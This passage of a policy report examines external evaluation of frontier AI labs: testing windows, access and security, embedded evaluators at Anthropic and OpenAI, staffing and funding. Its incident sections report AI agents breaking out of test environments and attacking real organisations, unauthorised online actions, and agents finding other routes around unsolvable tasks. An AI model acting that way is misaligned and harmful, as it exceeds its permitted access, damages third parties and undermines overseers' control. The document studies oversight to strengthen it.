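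| Developer and model | Longest window | Deepest model access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2–3 weeks | Helpful-only, filters off | After company review; no approval needed for separate tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–5 weeks | Filters off | Company staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Over 5 weeks | Helpful-only, filters off | After company review |

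These figures came largely from the companies and show the longest window any evaluator received, so typical windows may have been much shorter. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators, which makes the claims hard to check. Charnock and colleagues believed that no developer had given evaluators more than 20 business days, but xAI's answer implies more than 25. They also note that Apollo and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

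In July 2026, testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single rate-limited endpoint (the address to which software sends its requests) with other testers. If four evaluators equally shared the 200,000 tokens a minute assumed in the earlier budget, the example evaluation would take each of them 35 days instead of about nine. An evaluator can't plan for this unless it knows who else is using the endpoint and when.

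Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan blamed the short windows and limited access on the arrangement being voluntary. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator that complains publicly about a four-day window may not be given access again.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities. They rarely have time to design a new test, adapt an old one or rerun one that failed. But longer windows take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change during the window, so that the evaluator ends up testing a version customers never use.

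Access to token probabilities can make up for some lost time because it reduces the number of samples needed. Extra documents don't help in the same way, because an evaluator with four days won't get through 500 pages of internal test results and also run its own tests. A continuing programme has an advantage because its staff can read the documents and prepare their software before the testing window opens.

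### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on the weeks before release. "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted. The July attack on Hugging Face supports his view, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing. People also relied on GPT-5 before its public release. The Future of Life Institute found that outsiders finished testing it only after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company.

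Testing during training means examining checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unfinished model. If an evaluator tests three checkpoints and then the final model, and each round takes six person-weeks and $25,000 of compute, the total is 24 person-weeks and $100,000, four times what a single test before release would take. If the later rounds need only half the labour because the software already works, the total falls to 15 person-weeks, but compute still costs $100,000.

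In return, the evaluator gets a more even workload. It would know before the final testing window which results were close to a danger threshold and could spend its last days on those. The developer could also fix problems while it was still fairly easy to change course.

A good result from an early checkpoint may not hold for the finished model. Checkpoints can also reveal how a company trains its models, so developers are likely to guard them closely. Earlier testing also doesn't make the test environment safer. Chan said that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but it is hard to contain something much smarter than the people containing it.

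### Why developers limit access

Developers have secrets to protect, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator could use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company by default gives assessors models that are public or ready for release, and grants deeper access, with strict security measures, when an evaluation requires it.

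OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. One excerpt treats the outputs of any unreleased model, including individual versions and snapshots, as confidential. An evaluator who tested an early snapshot might therefore still have to keep its outputs confidential after the final model came out.

The weights are the most valuable secret, and they have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone then published the complete model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The RUSI report *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this case. The report drew on 39 experts and had Google's support.

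The Access–Risk Matrix rates each type of access against risks such as model theft, accidental exposure and stolen login details. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. Permission to change a model's internals receives the highest risk ratings overall, because an intruder could remove its safety controls or insert a backdoor. Ordinary queries are among the least risky, though an attacker could still use them to find jailbreaks or train an imitation of the model. Stolen credentials, and accounts that stay open after the work ends, make every type of access more dangerous.

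Hurel and colleagues divide the remedies into technical, procedural and contractual measures. For a fine-tuning test, the developer could keep the modified model in an isolated environment, require hardware security keys and have every login expire automatically. The developer and evaluator could arrange staff screening, session logs and a checklist for closing accounts. The contract could set a deadline for reporting a breach and require the evaluator to destroy data after the test.

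The report assigns all the technical controls to the developer but makes developers and evaluators jointly responsible for almost everything else, so evaluators also need staff for security. Adding a full-time security engineer would increase the 18-person base case by about 6%, which is manageable, but a team of three could hardly spare anyone for the job.

The scheme has two gaps. Its list of remedies has no separate entry for tampering with a model, even though write access is the riskiest type. The report also concentrates on human attackers and human mistakes, but within two months of its publication, the models themselves had become a reason to restrict testing.

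### How incidents stopped cyber evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment, or while interacting with one, and broke into the real systems of three organisations. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the incidents.

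Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in every 47,000. At that rate, a brief audit of 500 runs would probably find none, but a programme of 47,000 runs a year could expect about one a year. The rate should fall with better safeguards, though it may rise with future models.

Anthropic responded by pausing all external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that they had resumed. Reuters reported that the pause lasted several weeks, but in Anthropic's post, "several weeks" describes only a separate pause in some of its training.

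Such a pause can be costly for an evaluator. If a developer halts testing for five weeks, an evaluator with four cyber specialists assigned to that developer still pays for 20 person-weeks of their time. It could lend the specialists to another audit, unless it keeps staff for different developers strictly apart. A pause has less effect on work that depends on documents and interviews, and METR was able to begin its study of Anthropic's research speed on 12 August.

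The incidents also changed the conditions for later tests. Anthropic now asks everyone who tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

- run tests by default in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and check this before each evaluation;
- have the model under test try to escape from the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision;
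- confirm that each task can be solved, because agents look for other routes when it can't;
- state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

These precautions are sensible, but they take time. An evaluator that has ten business days and spends two of them on checks loses a fifth of its testing time. It can rehearse with an older model but can't finish the checks in advance, because Anthropic wants the new model itself to attempt the escape. Evaluators also now need access to the model's reasoning for safety monitoring as well as for their findings.

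Isolation can also make tests less realistic. Some evaluations need internet access, and the UK's AISI had deliberately provided it in a separate case where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic will now consider requests for internet access with the evaluator, depending on whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

Responsibility for the July incidents is hard to assign. The misconfigured environment belonged to a third party, but Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on that configuration as its only layer of defence. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* notes that evaluators work under contract to the developers, who generally set the testing conditions. An evaluator that brings its own test environment should settle beforehand who is liable if a model gets out of it.

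### Which shortage comes first

Developers and evaluators have disagreed for years about whether access or capacity is the main constraint. In a 2024 online discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that they knew of no third party that could perform a strong audit. METR conceded in reply that it couldn't promise thorough evaluations at short notice to every leading developer. But it said developers' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck, especially for work that takes little labour, such as reviewing a safety policy or placing an observer inside a company.

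The events of 2026 support METR's view of that kind of work. The monitoring tests at Anthropic and OpenAI show that one or two people can find a lot once a developer gives them access to its systems. SecureBio's short testing window for Astra and AISI's trouble with GPT-5.5 were also mainly access problems.

Developers' formal commitments also remain narrow. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its rules for managing the risks of new models. It requires an independent review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic itself judges the report "significantly redacted". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. In practice, Anthropic has given METR more than this rule requires, but it could stop without breaking the rule.

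The employee's doubt still applies to larger audits, because two AAL-2 audits a year at five developers would need more people than METR employs. Some tests also need infrastructure that few organisations other than major developers have. For this reason, when OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models before release to estimate the worst an attacker could do with them, it asked outside experts to review the work rather than repeat it.

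Nobody could have learned to audit a frontier developer without access to one, so limited access caused part of the 2024 shortage of audit capacity. Access still seems to be a tighter limit than capacity for tests before release, and at Google and Meta. At Anthropic, where METR now has six people, the tighter limit is more likely to be how much they can examine.

It matters who is blamed for a missed evaluation, because a shortage of evaluators can excuse the developer. Under the EU Code, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, signatories need not use an outside evaluator if they can't secure a qualified one after reasonable efforts. If a developer offers five days on a shared endpoint and no evaluator accepts, that doesn't show that evaluators are scarce. The 2024 METR comment suggested that if METR lacked the staff for an agreed evaluation, it and the developer would probably want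 to make that public. Publishing the reason for every missed evaluation would show which shortage was responsible.

### Terms to agree before work starts

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before the testing window opens, when it can still decline. The first eight terms below cover what it needs to plan the work, and the last follows from the events of July.

| Term | What to put in writing |
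|---|---|
| Model version | The exact snapshot, and whether the developer intends to release it |
| Safeguards | Which filters and safety training are on or off, ideally with access to both versions |
| Token quota | Total tokens and tokens per minute, whether cached tokens count, and who shares the endpoint |
| Days | At least 20 business days, starting when the connection works, with lost days added back |
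| Documents | A list of titles, with delivery before testing begins |
| Interviews | The number, length and roles of the people, and whether a manager may attend |
| Notice of changes | How soon the developer must report a change to the model or its safeguards, and which changes require a retest |
| Publication | A deadline for the developer's comments, the permitted grounds for redaction, and the right to disclose that redactions exist |
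| Suspension | Who can stop the work, what must happen before it restarts, and who pays the staff in the meantime |

A developer in a hurry may refuse some of the access or testing time an evaluator requests. If the evaluator accepts fewer days, it should decide then which tests to drop and list them in its report. Otherwise readers may assume that it ran those tests and found no problems.

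## Placing evaluators inside a developer for the long term

An evaluator that works inside a developer all year doesn't have to renegotiate access for every audit. Its staff have to learn how the company keeps its records only once, and they are already on site when something goes wrong. The closest arrangement so far is the one Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026.

### What Anthropic gave METR

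Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic, company hardware, and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. An embedded evaluator might hear in conversation about documents that an outside auditor may not know to request.

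Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The stakes will sometimes be high enough. For example, an architecture that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would weaken any monitor that reads the written reasoning.

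Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of these categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

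These terms are better than those METR had for its separate eleven-week study, in which Anthropic could redact anything non-public. But they may not produce a much fuller report, because some of what Anthropic redacted from that study might also fall under "architecture", depending on how the contract defines the word.

The embedded team works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material, Clubic reports. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but METR can't easily lend the team an extra person for a busy month or move one of its six members to an urgent investigation elsewhere.

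METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations, with the access Anthropic chooses to give | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; limited redactions, which the evaluator can dispute | None |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

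SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous edition. Anthropic is also in talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic gives newer partners less access at first, while it checks that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work.

Expanding evaluators' access in stages is sensible security practice, but the company under examination decides who gets more. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once the current review is finished. SecureBio is therefore writing a review that Anthropic has to approve while waiting for Anthropic to decide on its future access. Published criteria for expanding access, such as a security inspection and a minimum number of qualified staff, would reduce the pressure to be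 lenient.

The press accounts of METR's arrangement give no end date or notice period and don't mention whether Anthropic could end it after an unwelcome finding. A multi-year term would help METR recruit, since few people will leave a good job for one that could end within weeks.

By 5 November, METR's list of updates included no report identified as the embedded team's work. On 20 October METR published a review of another part of the August Risk Report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings, but the list doesn't connect it with the embedded team. It is too early to read much into this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that embedded evaluators publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. By that standard, the team's first report would be due by mid-January 2027.

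### What OpenAI agreed to

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Ten days later the company published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for the work. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 9 October OpenAI said it was finalising the contracts, and on 16 November it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

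The table shows the main terms, largely as Mowshowitz quotes them from the announcements. A dash marks a detail missing from the public accounts.

| Assessor | Subject | Length and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months, six people | Two reports; OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
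| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards success) | – | – |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | One report, with nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | – | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

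Apollo's staffing and METR's access are both substantial. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, roughly the earlier estimate for a whole AAL-2 audit. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and will be able to sample checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records.

However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that these are fixed-term projects on chosen subjects, with access well short of an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz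 adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but checking a claim from a five-minute conversation can take several days.

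Transluce got some useful protections. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

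The pilots could also lead to repeat visits. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and with broader access. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring, but the two have not settled the scope. The new assessment could let METR check the fixes OpenAI made after the summer's exercise.

OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord doesn't require evaluators to work inside the company, so Google, Meta and xAI could probably satisfy it with an ordinary external audit.

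### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, between Altman's promise and the contracts, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Two of the three linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of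 speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it agreed with the letter on the need to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the alleged breach involved sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

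Outsiders can't settle this, since OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Both accounts could be partly true if Korbak and OpenAI disagreed about what his job allowed him to share. Balesni and Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November but acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

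Whoever is right, the dispute makes embedded evaluation harder. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company would then learn who had come forward, which gives employees another reason to be cautious.

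A developer could reduce the problem by restricting what evaluators can disclose instead of what staff can tell them. Embedded evaluators have already agreed to keep secrets, and the developer can redact their reports, so it could promise in writing not to discipline anyone for telling them something in good faith. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would also help.

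### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous risk-taking early. According to Clubic, Anthropic accepts that the comparison isn't perfect.

The comparison describes access reasonably well. Someone who sees a company's private records every week is more likely to notice a change than someone who visits once a year.

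Bank examiners have much more authority than METR's evaluators. A bank can't refuse its regulator's examiners or make them leave, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If Anthropic ignored a warning, METR could publish its concerns but couldn't order the company to stop a training run. But bank examiners usually report in confidence to their regulator, so METR has more freedom to tell the public what it finds. METR's influence depends heavily on that freedom, which every redaction reduces.

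Bank examiners can measure a bank against legal requirements, such as a minimum amount of capital. METR has few such requirements to measure Anthropic against. It can check whether Anthropic follows its own policies, but it has to argue from the evidence about whether those policies are good enough.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank supervision is unfavourable to Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. Six people are starting at Anthropic, which changes much faster than a bank.

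### Six people or fifty

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell said. Based on his experience with large security audits, he expects a small team to find real problems in the areas it has time to examine but give false assurance about the rest.

He is probably right about an audit of the whole company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with three areas:

- how the developer monitors its internal agents;
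- the agents' permissions and security controls;
- the alignment of the models.

A team of six could put two people on each of three areas, but it would then have nobody to cover biological weapons, the theft of model weights or how the company makes safety decisions.

Even so, six people working 30 audit weeks each provide 180 person-weeks a year, far more than the roughly 28 that the eleven-week study took or the 72 per developer that the earlier base case allows for a continuing programme. METR's single researcher found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, which is good reason to expect useful findings from six people in a year.

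Krell himself would rather have the arrangement than not. He calls it a pilot and wants to see whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic in the same article, mainly because companies rarely give outsiders this kind of access. Both views are compatible with starting small, as long as METR's reports identify the areas the team hasn't examined.

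As an illustration, an evaluator that places six people at each of five developers would need 30 people, and more once it allows for leave, rotation and management.

| What the evaluator needs | Extra people | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Six people at each of five developers | 30 | 30 |
| Cover for holidays, illness and training, if each person works 44 weeks a year | 6 | 36 |
| Three-month handovers, if each person serves two years | 4 | 40 |
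| Two shared specialists each in biology, cybersecurity and interpretability | 6 | 46 |
| One manager for each developer | 5 | 51 |

That is slightly more than METR's entire staff. Halving each team to three people would reduce the total to 31, a cut of only about 40%, because the specialists and managers would still be needed. The estimate also depends on specialists being able to move between developers. If each developer insisted on the kind of separation Anthropic has, the evaluator would need six separate specialists for each one, raising the total to 75.

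Several evaluators could share the work, as they will at OpenAI. Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire together have more staff and a wider range of skills than any one of them. But each studies its own subject, and none is responsible for judging OpenAI's overall risk. If Transluce finds that the alignment tests miss a type of deception, Apollo needs to know, because it is studying whether OpenAI's models deceive. A lead evaluator with permission to see all four sets of findings could connect Transluce's finding to Apollo's work.

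### Signs that an embedded team is failing

Outsiders can't watch an embedded team at work, but the team could publish a few figures that would show whether it was coping.

Evaluators inside a developer can accumulate a backlog of important material that nobody has read. Suppose the developer produces 150 hours of relevant reading a week, and six evaluators spend half of their combined 240 hours on it. The backlog grows by 30 hours a week, or 390 hours in a quarter. If AI then doubles the developer's output to 300 hours of reading a week, the backlog grows by 180 hours a week, six times as fast. A team that was nearly keeping up can fall far behind within a few months.

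Evaluators can use software to sort material, but under pressure they may depend on it too much. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site at OpenAI and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

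Some backlog is inevitable, since the evaluators don't need to read every routine document. A better measure than the backlog's size is the share of high-priority material that a person has read within, say, two weeks. If that share falls for two quarters in a row, the team needs more people or a narrower scope.

It also matters who chooses what the evaluators investigate. A developer can fill all of an embedded team's time with useful requests, such as testing a new monitor before launch. Each request may be reasonable, but after a year of them the evaluators would in effect be consultants. The team could record who proposed each investigation and reserve perhaps half of its time for investigations it proposes itself. Transluce's plan to publish OpenAI's refusals would give the public similar information, because repeated refusals on one subject would be informative even without the documents.

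Evaluators who spend several years in a developer's office may hesitate to embarrass colleagues they like or to offend a possible employer. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, already argue that METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic, partly because both have roots in the AI safety movement. Fixed terms would help, but replacing evaluators too often would lose much of the knowledge that makes embedding them worthwhile.

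Replacing two of the six evaluators each year would limit the average stay to three years and keep four experienced people at any time. METR would have to start replacing people well before the third anniversary, because those who arrived together might leave together. Anyone who left might have to wait before working on a competitor. If the wait were six months, two departures a year would leave METR with one fewer full-time person for audits of other developers, though those waiting could still work on public models.

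The last sign is a growing list of problems that nobody has rechecked. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators follow up on corrective measures. An embedded team can do this more easily than a visiting one because it still has access when the fix arrives. Suppose a team reports 40 weaknesses in a year, the company says it has fixed 35, and the team has tested five of the fixes. The public would have only the company's word that the other 30 fixes worked.

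OpenAI's request for time to fix problems before publication is fair when a report would show attackers how to exploit them. Without a deadline, a slow repair could delay a report indefinitely. The contract could, for example, give the company 90 days, after which the evaluator may publish a general description of the weakness even if the company hasn't fixed it.

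## Paying for audits without losing independence

A continuing audit programme needs funding every year, including years when its findings displease potential funders. Developers have the most money to spend on audits, but they also gain the most from a lenient auditor. An evaluator can also turn to donors, investors or governments, or to a fund that several developers pay into.

### What 18 people would cost

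The 18-person programme in the earlier staffing estimate audits five developers twice a year. An illustrative budget for it could use these assumptions:

- each person costs $440,000 a year, which is 44 working weeks at the earlier rate of $10,000, including overheads;
- each of the ten audits runs four evaluations like the earlier $25,000 example, and the evaluator buys the tokens;
- security takes one extra engineer, plus $260,000 for consultants, testing and equipment;
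- legal work takes 500 hours of outside lawyers' time at $800 an hour, plus $100,000 for liability insurance.

The table also assumes that evaluators lengthen their tasks as models improve. Based on the UK institute's cyber tests, an evaluation would cost about 3.4 to 5.9 times as much each year as the year before if token prices stayed constant.

| Item, in millions of dollars | First year | Second year | Third year |
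|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Compute | 1.0 | 3.4–5.9 | 11.8–34.6 |
| Security | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Legal work and insurance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10.1 | 12.6–15.0 | 21.0–43.7 |

Staff account for 78% of the first year's budget, but by the third year compute is the largest item. If token prices halved every year, compute would cost between $3.0 million and $8.6 million in the third year, and staff might still cost more than compute.

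The salary figure may be too low. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in a fundraising appeal that METR's ability to recruit depends partly on fundraising because pay at AI companies is soaring. Raising salaries by half would add about $4 million a year. In late 2025, METR estimated that each of its three main workstreams could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. These workstreams are research programmes, not audit teams, but the estimate is a reason to think $10 million is more likely to be too little than too much.

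Security costs will probably rise with access. METR (2026) disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, in March, attackers stole a key for running public models. METR investigated with its security consultants and believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator holding a developer's internal documents would have more to lose. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) calls for governments to require evaluators to match their security to the sensitivity of their access.

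### Five sources of money

| Source | How it works | Current example | How long the money lasts | Pressure on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fees | The developer hires the evaluator | Anthropic and Accenture's Faculty | Until the contract ends | To keep the client |
| Donations | Donors pay, and the evaluator works for the developer free of charge | METR | Until the grants run out | To satisfy donors, and to keep free tokens |
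| Investment | Investors buy shares in a company that sells tests | Vals AI | Until the company has spent the cash | To increase sales, often to developers |
| Public budget | A government pays through a grant, a contract or its own institute | The European AI Office's contract with METR | Usually a budget cycle or contract term | To suit the government's aims |
| Pooled levy | Developers pay into a fund that hires evaluators | Proposed | While companies keep paying, or for as long as a law makes them | To satisfy the fund's managers |

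A programme can combine several of these funding arrangements. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic is using different ones for different evaluators until a pooled or public system exists.

### When the developer pays

The quickest way to start an audit is for the AI company to pay the auditor directly. On 18 September, six days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, Anthropic announced that Faculty would work inside the company, testing its models and safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for this directly because it considers the work urgent, but thinks long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources".

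According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That averages at least $200 million a year per company, about 20 times the first-year budget above. But this investment isn't Faculty's fee for examining Anthropic. Accenture describes its investment more broadly, as spending on AI safety, and its press release includes the standard warning that such expectations are not guarantees.

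Accenture could afford to lose the audit work, since it has about 9,000 clients and annual revenue of about $70 billion. Its other business with Anthropic is a bigger worry. In December 2025 the two companies announced a unit of about 30,000 Accenture professionals who would learn to use Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture* (2025). In Anthropic's announcement, Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, recommended the combination of Claude and Accenture's expertise to clients. If Faculty reported a serious fault in Claude, it would be criticising a product its parent company helps to sell.

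*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while also auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. This is only one case, but the paper also cites empirical research on financial auditing, which found that incentives such as dependence on a client systematically bias findings in management's favour.

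A biased AI evaluator could favor the developer without writing anything false, for example by calling a weakness "moderate" instead of "serious" or by deciding against one more test. Readers would find this very hard to detect, especially if the developer had also redacted some of the evidence.

Large companies pay their own financial auditors, so direct payment doesn't make an audit worthless. But financial auditors must follow detailed standards, and regulators can punish them. AI evaluators have far fewer standards to follow and much less regulatory oversight.

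On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on the minimum conditions for independence. The Straits Times lists three:

- no frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator;
- the evaluator has no other significant commercial business with such companies;
- no payment depends on the evaluator's findings.

Faculty's work at Anthropic appears to fail the second condition because of Accenture's Claude business. The third condition would still allow an ordinary fee. A developer could pay in full for a harsh report and then hire another evaluator the next year, so the evaluator would have a reason to be lenient even though no payment formally depended on its findings. A long contract that the developer can't cancel over an unwelcome report would weaken that incentive.

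### METR's donations and free tokens

METR charges no fees and takes no money from AI companies. It also can't accept gifts from employees of frontier developers or gifts made at their direction. Most of its income comes from donations, and its supporters include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, according to METR.

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because commitments are promises that may cover several years, arrive in instalments or depend on conditions. Spread over three years, $71 million would be about $24 million a year. Over five years it would be about $14 million a year, only slightly more than METR received in 2024.

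METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a grant of about $38 million for Canary, a project run with the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of the grant would support work at METR. That share was more than METR's total contributions for 2024, so METR presumably received or recorded some of it in other years.

At $440,000 per person, $71 million would employ 50 people for a little over three years, with nothing left for compute. That would give staff some security, but a programme meant to run for a decade would have to raise the money again several times.

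Donors can also influence findings. Some people give to METR because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they might give less after a run of reassuring reports. Fees from a developer would instead encourage reassuring findings. METR's long list of donors limits the influence of any one of them, and gifts through its main online donation service are unrestricted, according to METR's *Why donate?*. METR can therefore move that money between audits without asking the donor.

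Critics such as David Sacks still object to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's ban on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies addresses part of this objection, but the wording on its donations page doesn't mention investors. A donor with a large stake in Anthropic could lose money if METR published a damaging report. Publishing the size of each large gift and the donor's holdings in AI companies would let readers judge the conflict.

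Free tokens are a harder problem because their value is growing. In the example budget, compute is about 10% of the cost in the first year and 56% to 79% in the third. If developers supplied all the compute, an evaluator that refused their cash would still depend on them for more than half of its resources by the third year. The evaluator could avoid this dependence by paying list price for tokens whenever a model has one, but it would then need to raise at least twice as much money as in the first year.

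More money doesn't immediately produce more auditors. In September 2026 Barnes said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR's large funding commitments should at least help it compete on pay.

### Investors and the need to grow

Companies that sell tests can raise money from investors instead. CNBC reports that Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. At the same assumed cost per person, that would pay 30 people for three years without any revenue. Inc. Russia reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round and that Vals AI's revenue is eight times what it was in 2025.

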